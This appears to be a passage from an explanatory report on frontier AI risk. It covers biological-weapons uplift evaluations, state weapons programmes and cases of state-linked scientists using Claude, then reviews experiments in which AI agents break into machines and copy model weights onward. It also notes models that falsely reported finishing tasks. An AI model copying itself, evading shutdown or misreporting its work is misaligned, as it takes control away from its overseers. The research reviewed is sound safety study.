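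The September verdict is based on a small number of expert judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees with it, but estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the main evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated task, the reviewers calculated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check its biological findings, although it had done so for other kinds of risk.

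Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. During 2026 Anthropic changed CB-2 from significant help in general to replacing the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, since help with any other part of the work no longer counts. This is a good objection, because a model that saved a competent team a year of failed experiments could bring a weapon closer without replacing a leading virologist. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) proposes extra levels between CB-1 and CB-2 to cover such help, and notes that Anthropic had already introduced protections against both kinds of risk for Mythos 5.

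OpenAI's equivalent levels are High, for models that could help novices create known threats, and Critical, for models that could help experts create highly dangerous new ones or could carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also rates that model High for biology and chemistry, but Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

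Some of OpenAI's newer tests require a model to do more than answer questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, which could show whether it helps researchers decide what to try. In another, it runs weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, designing the experiment, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the simulation would be worrying.

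In another test, OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science ask a version of the model without safeguards for ideas for new biological threats. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the test shows much less about what a trained team could get from the same model.

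Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a comparable level for models that give substantial help to actors with low or medium resources. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for this level, and the company took precautions while it investigated further.

Trials with people are rarer than these expert reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had run one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had access to a version of Claude without safeguards, and others did not. Claude's help to participants contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview lists two more uplift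 trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. A good written plan is still much weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

### Biological design tools

Scientists can't tell whether a molecule proposed by a design tool works until they make it. The tool can save them from making thousands of poor candidates, so it most helps people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

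In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. The team started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage, made about 300 of the AI's designs in the laboratory and found 16 that worked. Some of the new viruses outcompeted the original in laboratory tests.

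The experiment showed that an AI model can design a whole genome whose parts work together, which is harder than designing a single protein. But a virus that infects bacteria cannot infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The scientists could also test a design quickly and safely by checking whether it killed bacteria in a dish. No such test can show whether a new virus would cause disease in people or spread between them. About 95% of the designs failed even under these favourable conditions, and experts chose the starting point and ran every test. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that anyone could now design a human pathogen.

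General models are starting to do some of the work of design tools. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test of how well its life-science model predicts the effect of changes to a protein on what the protein does. General models can also help people build design tools. Some developers withhold some information about their tools to protect their commercial value or prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from published papers. SecureBio, which helped build the test, found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published tools in some cases.

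Withholding a tool's code may therefore give less protection than its developers hope, at least when they have described the tool in a paper. Anyone who rebuilt it would still need the skill to judge the designs it produces and a laboratory to test them in.

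## Would AI help matter to a state biological weapons programme?

AI could save a state weapons programme time in research, where models and design tools already help ordinary biologists. It would probably help less with the production and testing that held back earlier programmes, and it doesn't change most of the reasons states rarely use biological weapons. No public evidence shows a state weapons programme using AI, but these programmes are so secret that the lack of evidence means little.

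### The treaty and the four accused states

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 members and no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and only China voted with it.

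Members promise to declare relevant laboratories and research every year. According to the US State Department's annual compliance report (2025), more than 110 of the 186 members at the time did so in 2024. The report also gives the American government's findings for 2024 on four countries.

| Country | American finding | Declarations under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, inherited from the Soviet Union | Files every year, but has never disclosed its military sites |
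| North Korea | Has a dedicated national programme | Filed once, in 1990, with nothing to report |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive use | Has filed twice since 2011, both times incompletely |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s, and does toxin research that raises concern | Has filed every year since 1989, but never mentioned the old programme |

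All four governments deny breaking the treaty. The State Department says that Russia and North Korea have weapons programmes, but it is less certain about Iran and China. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep the option open, and it lacks the information to tell whether China ended its old programme as the treaty requires.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Federation of American Scientists criticised an earlier edition in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence*. Some of the evidence may be classified, but American agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003, so their word alone isn't proof. The case against Russia has the best independent support, because President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, though that doesn't prove it continues.

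Of the four findings, only the one on China mentions AI. The State Department judged that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. Most countries with university biology departments could also use such tools. The Washington Times (2025) reported the judgement as a much stronger claim, that China's military was already using AI in this research.

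### What held the Soviet programme back

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while building the largest known biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and had a generous budget and state protection. It produced weapons, but slowly, and achieved less for the money than its planners wanted.

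In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues that materials and published information are seldom the main obstacle to building biological weapons. The knowledge that matters belongs to people and teams, who acquire it by working together on particular equipment, and much of it is lost when they disperse. A government therefore can't simply buy a capability or copy one from documents.

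Her best example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took over production of an anthrax weapon in the 1980s. The new team had the written procedures from an existing military site in Russia, but it still needed experienced staff from that site and years of further work before the process ran reliably. Written procedures were not enough even between two plants in the same programme, so a foreign programme working from scientific papers should do worse.

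After a successful laboratory experiment, a weapons programme must still produce the agent in quantity, ensure that it survives storage, and build a delivery system that doesn't destroy it. Different specialists handle these problems, and solving one can make another worse, so the specialists need to talk to one another. Soviet secrecy made that difficult. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after promotion into an inner circle.

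Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts this with the American programme, which ended in 1969. It kept many of its specialists together for years and let them work across disciplines. Iraq's programme was well funded but produced crude weapons of doubtful effectiveness. She argues that good management can matter as much as scientific talent, and that the secrecy that protects an illegal programme also makes it less competent.

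### Would AI lower these barriers?

AI that diagnoses failed experiments weakens one part of this argument. New recruits once had to learn some things from veterans, including what had probably gone wrong when an experiment failed. Current models give this kind of advice well, at least in writing. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the novice trial and found that some failures that seemed to show a lack of skill were due to inadequate advice. A programme whose best people had retired might recover some of their knowledge by giving a model its old records.

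AI could also make a weapons programme easier to keep secret. A small group that can consult a model on a closed network has less need to bring in outside specialists, each of whom might talk or defect. However, a model cannot provide results that officials have withheld from it, so a government would have to choose between strictly limiting access to information and giving the model enough to be useful.

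Other parts of the argument hold up better. Few records of weapons production and testing are public, so models have had little such material to train on. The work also involves physical trials, which cannot be rushed. A model also cannot easily correct for a bad organisation. If managers punish failure and staff falsify their results, the model will plan from false data. Advice also does little to overcome limits on equipment. The State Department judged that China probably could not make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

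Suppose a new programme needs three years for research, then seven for production and testing. If AI halved the research time, the total would fall from ten years to eight and a half. Even instant research would leave seven. But if AI halved the research time and also cut the later work by a fifth, the total would be 7.1 years. These figures are invented, and real stages overlap, but they show that once AI has sped up research, modest help with production and testing could save a state almost as much time as eliminating the remaining research time.

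The same AI model might help an experienced weapons programme more than a new one, even though the new one has more to learn. A state that already has a working programme, as the United States believes Russia does, may have solved many production problems decades ago. If it wanted a new agent, research could be a larger share of the remaining work, so AI would shorten the project by more.

### From novices to state scientists

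Most controlled evidence on AI and biology comes from studies of novices, so it could overstate or understate how much AI would help a state programme. A state scientist already has much of what AI gives a beginner. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI gave novices no advantage on the task for which they were given the key scientific paper, and a professional team would normally start with that paper.

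Trained people can also do more with AI help. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial may have been held back by being unable to carry out good advice, but state scientists have the skills to use it. They are also more likely to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. Even experts have gaps in their knowledge, since the best models outscore virologists on written questions within the virologists' own specialities.

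Design tools make the difference larger, because a tool with a high failure rate can still be valuable to an organisation that can make and test many designs. In the experiment with AI-designed bacteriophages, the laboratory tested about 300 designs and found 16 that worked, or about one in twenty. Someone able to make and test only five would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding even one that worked.

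States can also pay for automated laboratories, where software plans experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next round. Automation turns some manual skill into instructions that a machine can repeat, so it challenges Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument more directly than a chatbot does. But it works best when a machine can measure success quickly and cheaply, and much of what a weapons programme needs to know, including how an agent behaves outside the laboratory, can't be measured that way.

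Trials that test whether AI helps novices are therefore poor evidence of whether it would help a state. Even a trial in which AI turned novices into competent technicians would show little about states, which already employ such people.

### Scientists at state institutions using Claude

The closest thing to direct evidence about states is the biology chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Most of the scientists had links to state institutions or state funding. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and it did not claim that anyone intended harm.

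In the first case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

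How much Claude helped varied widely between the cases. A researcher working on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. But Anthropic's safeguards had confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic's filter did little to impede two further projects on toxins, because it was built to keep novices away from known agents that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

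Two outside experts who reviewed the report before its release found the cases alarming. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to try to build dangerous pathogens. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more cautious, telling Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The published evidence supports his caution. Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of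 them ordinary civilian science. Military institutes also do defensive research, and scientists may hide their location simply because Anthropic does not serve their country.

However, innocent explanations don't rule out a weapons programme. Most Biopreparat researchers believed their work was basic science or defence, so a scientist can sincerely describe a project as peaceful and still be wrong about its purpose. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published two weeks after the Anthropic report, says more generally that almost nothing can be inferred about a person's intent from their use of a biological tool.

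Even under the worst interpretation, the cases show little uplift. Writing grant applications faster saves scientists some tedious work, but a secret weapons programme gets its money from a ministry and may not need to apply for grants. The toxin projects are more relevant because Claude helped with the research itself. Anthropic did not report whether any of the resulting designs worked in a laboratory.

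A careful weapons programme would probably never appear in such a report. It could run an open-weight model inside its own institute, where no company could read its questions. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, about fifteen years after it was founded, even though it had employed thousands of people who might have talked.

The lack of public exposure is only weak evidence that no state weapons programme is using AI. If you think there is a 50% chance that some programme is using it, and that such a programme would have had a 10% chance of being exposed by now, the lack of any exposure should lower your estimate only to about 47%.

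### Where the expert assessments disagree

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. Its expert committee concluded that AI tools could design fairly simple molecules, including toxins, but not a new virus, partly because the necessary training data did not exist. The committee also stressed that someone still has to make and test whatever a tool proposes. The bacteriophage experiment made part of this conclusion out of date within six months, though the researchers worked from an existing virus that infects only bacteria.

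RAND has published work on both sides. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers planning a biological attack over several weeks, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that safety tests had relied too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge. They said people can put much of this supposedly unspoken skill into words, and that models already on sale could pass it on. Jia and colleagues took a similar position in 2026.

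The *International AI Safety Report 2026* falls between these views. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, and that it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold people back.

The main disagreement is over how much of the difficult knowledge people can write down. If most of it can be written down, amateurs can learn it from a good model, and the barrier that has stopped them is weaker than it looks. Otherwise, an amateur with a model will usually fail in the lab.

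Neither answer is very reassuring about states. If a lack of practical skill is what holds amateurs back, a state laboratory that already has the skill is well placed to use whatever else AI provides, which is a reason to pay more attention to professionals. These assessments mostly considered individuals or small groups, and none measured what AI does for a professional weapons team. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk does concern teams trying to develop new weapons, and the company has found it increasingly hard to show that its models fall below that threshold.

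### Why states hold back

A state that can make a biological weapon may still see little use for one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, describes such weapons as potentially cheap and devastating, but slower and less predictable than the alternatives. A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and one campaign reportedly made thousands of Japanese soldiers ill. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, his advisers doubted its military value, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

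These objections apply much less to small operations. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) assesses that most states with chemical or biological programmes developed their weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings and special operations. The American intelligence agencies also expected Russia to keep observing the norm against large-scale use unless its war in Ukraine changed significantly. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so a government that poisons one opponent need not fear an epidemic at home, and it may hope to escape blame.

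AI would therefore change the incentives least for contagious agents, the weapons that people fear most, because even a better-designed one could still come back to harm the attacker. That might change if AI also let a government protect its own population in secret, but protecting millions of people would be hard to hide. Toxins are more worrying, both because states have more plausible uses for them and because two of Anthropic's five cases show that safeguards designed to stop novices can let expert work on toxins through.

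Deterrence also depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a deterrent in its own right, alongside a society's ability to withstand an attack. AI might help investigators trace an outbreak, or help an attacker disguise one. No public evidence shows which effect will be larger by 2028.

Fear of a rival's programme could matter more than anything AI does in the laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that if the United States tries to keep a decisive lead in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may come to distrust American intentions in biology too. Each side could then expand its "defensive" research and alarm the other. The Cold War offers a precedent. Former Soviet officials have said that Moscow never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons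 in 1969, and the Soviet programme grew enormously afterwards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Presidents Trump and Xi to begin working on the problem at their September 2026 summit. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement as "disconnected from reality". Verification would be difficult. The existing treaty has operated for half a century without inspectors, and a model running on a defence institute's private computers would be easier to hide than a production plant. Talks could still reduce the risk of a misunderstanding if, for instance, each government explained what its military laboratories used AI for, although neither could fully check the other's account.

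## Can an AI system copy itself onto another machine?

AI systems can copy themselves onto another machine under laboratory conditions. In an experiment published in May 2026, agents running on open-weight models broke into a second machine, copied their own weights and harness onto it, and started a copy that could do the same to a third. The researchers had made the machines easy to break into, fitted them with suitable chips, and told the agents where to find them. A defended company network would be a much harder test. The best closed model in the experiment installed a copy far more often, but it was copying a different model, because its own weights stay on its developer's servers.

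### Five stages

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, so it can't copy itself by writing them out. An agent with access to the computer's files can instead copy the file that holds the weights and start a new instance.

Copying the file is one of five stages:

1. The agent finds another computer with enough memory and suitable chips.
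2. It gains control of that computer by renting it, logging in or breaking in.
3. It moves its weights and harness there.
4. It installs the supporting software, loads the weights and gets the copy to respond.
5. The copy, which also needs a set of instructions, repeats the process on a third machine.

Researchers usually complete some of these stages for the AI system, so a success doesn't show that the system could complete those stages itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave agents the login for a second machine. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests the parts of replication separately. In *SOCK* (2025), Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues accepted copies that left out the weights. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade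 Research added the stage of breaking into the other machine.

| Study | Find a machine | Gain control | Move weights and harness | Start the copy | Copy repeats the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Login supplied | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| AISI | Renting, as a separate task | Renting, as a separate task | Separate task | Separate task | Separate task |
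| Raizada and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied | Program files only | Separate task, on the first machine | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues | Supplied | Tested, on planted flaws | Tested | Tested | Tested, for open-weight models |

### Tests in 2024 and 2025

In the title of its first paper on the subject, in December 2024, the Fudan group announced that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line", a limit that AI should not cross, according to several international statements. In the larger study, which followed in March 2025, Pan and colleagues built agents from 32 models and gave each ten tries. They chose open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the developer's server, which the developer could switch off.

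The agent had to use the login, transfer its files, and start both the model and the harness on the second machine. The researchers didn't tell it how. They also left some necessary software off the list that came with the agent, so it had to notice what was missing. An attempt succeeded if the model and harness were both running at the end and the copy answered a greeting. Agents with larger models had two hours, and the others had 40 minutes.

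Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in seven of ten tries, and a model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in three. An agent that succeeds one time in ten on average still has a 35% chance of failing all ten tries, so some of the other 21 may also be able to copy themselves occasionally. Success rates rose with the models' scores on a general benchmark (correlation 0.69), which suggests that the agents were using ordinary computer skills.

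Shortly before, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the subtasks replication requires. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had used weaker harnesses, but couldn't check because neither had published enough detail. The Fudan results show that several models could self-replicate by early 2025 under the looser definition, but not under the stricter one, which requires a break-in.

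RepliBench is broader. It divides replication into obtaining the weights, deploying them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the new machines while evading people who want to shut them down. It has 20 families of tasks (the announcement gives the number of individual tasks as both 65 and 86), including signing up for a simulated cloud account, smuggling weights out of a secured system, and setting up copies that can themselves make copies.

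AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. These scores overstate how close the model came to full replication, because a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time is more likely than not to get credit. The tests may also have missed some real ability, because models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

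No model passed the simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching forged document. The models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models could not yet perform every part of autonomous replication. This doesn't conflict with the Fudan results, since the Fudan agents already had access to their weights, paid for nothing and faced nobody trying to stop them. AISI added that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, and that even a model that passes them all might fail to combine them.

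By mid-2025, the success rate on AISI's simplified replication tests had passed 60%, up from under 5% in 2023, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI stressed that it had seen this improvement only in controlled, simplified environments and considered real-world replication unlikely at the time. A system could also succeed on 60% of the separate tasks and still rarely complete the whole sequence. The figure is now well over a year old, and the more recent evidence comes from experiments that run the stages together.

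SOCK shows how much a reported success rate can depend on what counts as self-copying. Eight models attempted five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The easiest task asked the agent to copy its own program into the folder where it was already working, and the hardest to copy it to a neighbouring test machine. By default, each machine had one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a capable model. The copied program still has to send its requests to the original model, so none of these successes would have counted as self-copying under Fudan's definition.

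### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to have a model break into a machine and copy itself there in a single run. The agent began on one machine, with the files it needed. A second machine hosted a web application with one flaw, through which the agent could get a login for the machine. The researchers gave the agent the address and told it to take control and install a working copy. Without human help, the agent had to find the flaw, exploit it, choose a way to transfer the files and get the model running. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

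The open-weight models, which were versions of Qwen made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, so they copied the largest Qwen model instead. That model has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took full control | Moved the weights | Started the model | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
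|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 of 127 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
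| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% | 27% |

All the percentages except those in the last column leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

For the closed models, breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4 took full control of the machine in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Six months later, Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer. It started the copied model in 26 runs, but only six of those copies answered. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure was 29 of 34. GPT-5.4 mostly failed after moving the weights but before starting the model.

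Installing a very large model on an unfamiliar machine is routine work for a system administrator, and companies train their models to do this kind of work well. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months probably came from that general training, since there is no evidence in the experiment that Anthropic was teaching Claude to replicate. If so, a developer could hardly limit this part of self-replication without making its model worse at legitimate jobs.

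The Qwen models failed more often at the break-in. With these models, the agent that broke in also had to launch a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of room for text before finishing. Qwen3.5-122B took full control in 30 runs, launched the second agent in 15 of them and got a working copy in nine. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the launch to agents running out of room or to transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is generous, since an agent outside the laboratory would face the same constraints. But the researchers had not tailored the harness to the task, and a better one might well prevent some of these failures.

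### What refusals do to the figures

GPT-5.4 produced 12 working copies, which is 33% of the 36 runs in which it cooperated and 15% of all 82 runs. The 33% figure is the better measure of capability, while the 15% figure is closer to what a customer would have got from the model with its refusals in place. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B ties GPT-5.4 at 33% when refusals are excluded, but leads by 27% to 15% when they are included.

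Leaving out refusals means assuming that the model would have done equally well in the runs it refused. The researchers used 22 versions of the instructions, some describing the task as a contest or a safety test, so the remaining runs may over-represent the versions the model refused less often.

Refusals were also inconsistent across targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the runs against the first target, none of the 114 against the second and 78% of those against the third. The researchers suspected that the name of one target was causing refusals, so they built a replacement with a different name. For an open-weight model, the figures that exclude refusals are more relevant, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

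### Copies that make copies

To test the fifth stage, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, then had the copy on that machine attack a new target. For Qwen3.5-122B, this second step produced a working copy in 9% of runs without a refusal, and a third step did so in 6%. The rate for the first target was 19%, so a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06) if the agent had one attempt at each step.

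The best-known result used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines, with no saved states. The researchers started one agent on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. Each target had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

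This shows that a copy of a small open-weight model can continue the process without help. We can't tell how reliably it can do so, because the researchers report only one such chain and no success rate. If each step had succeeded as often as this model's attempts on the first target, about 4% of chains would have got that far (0.33³). The researchers had also set up each machine to point to the next one.

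### What the experiment made easy

The flaws were of types common in real software, but they were easy to exploit. Each application also gave the agent a login that real websites rarely expose, so an attacker would normally need more steps to get from the website to the machine running it. Air and colleagues reply that hacking skill is advancing separately, and that their main contribution is about what happens after the break-in.

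Later tests support the first part of that reply. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted flaw. With their cyber safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. At least the strongest models, then, no longer need a planted flaw to break into a test network, but these two are closed models and can't simply copy their own weights to another machine.

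The targets also had no firewalls or intrusion detection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes his view that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. His main objection was to the size of the files. He said that for a skilled attacker, sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He thought the experiment was probably the first of its kind.

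Air and colleagues anticipate this objection, pointing out that organisations working with AI routinely move files of this size and run model servers, so the traffic may not stand out. This is a fair point for the machines that matter most, because a copy needs AI chips and the owners of such chips are used to large models. Some agents also downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website without anyone suggesting it, so the first machine did not have to send them.

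Their argument about speed is weaker. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which they contrast with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. But that median covers intrusions in general, and many intruders try to avoid detection. Moving 119 gigabytes would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes, which a network administrator might notice long before the tenth day.

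The agents did not have to look for a target either. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server it could break into that also had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues accept that this is probably the main obstacle, since few servers on the internet qualify. They expect it to ease as capable models get smaller and more organisations install AI chips. The two Qwen3.6 models already ran on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The following month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described agents that found their own targets, though within test networks.

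The hardest limitation to dismiss is that Claude and GPT copied another model's weights rather than their own. An agent that installs Qwen on a new machine has not replicated itself, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 is not a self-replication rate. Models that tried to copy their own weights had success rates from zero to 33%. Air and colleagues present the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up. This is reasonable, given that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests in July 2026.

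To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems and then find hardware able to run them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that replication by something as powerful as Mythos was not currently feasible because of the resources it would need. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the study, warned in The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be able to steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment shows only that small open-weight models can already copy themselves to suitable, poorly secured machines. It did not test whether a model could steal its weights from a developer.

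### Copying onto cheap devices

A model that could run on household electronics would have far more machines to copy itself to. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe several tests of this idea at Anthropic. The researchers first split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

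A separate test covered the fourth stage, where many of Palisade's runs had failed. A model with only 9 billion parameters had to get another small model working on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies could therefore get better at this stage without further training.

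Anthropic then placed an agent on one of eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had come close to Opus 4.6 in some of AISI's cyber tests, reached all eight in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

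Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. The instructions matter little when assessing what an agent can do, since a hostile government could give the same ones. The missing password is a more serious problem because it removed the second stage entirely. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound.

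GLM-5.2 also installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, instead of itself, so this test has the same gap as Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT. GLM-5.2 is too large for such devices, and the models that would fit could not yet complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That would still not show that small models can break into real devices, because anyone could enter the test machines.

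## Could copies keep spreading and survive removal?

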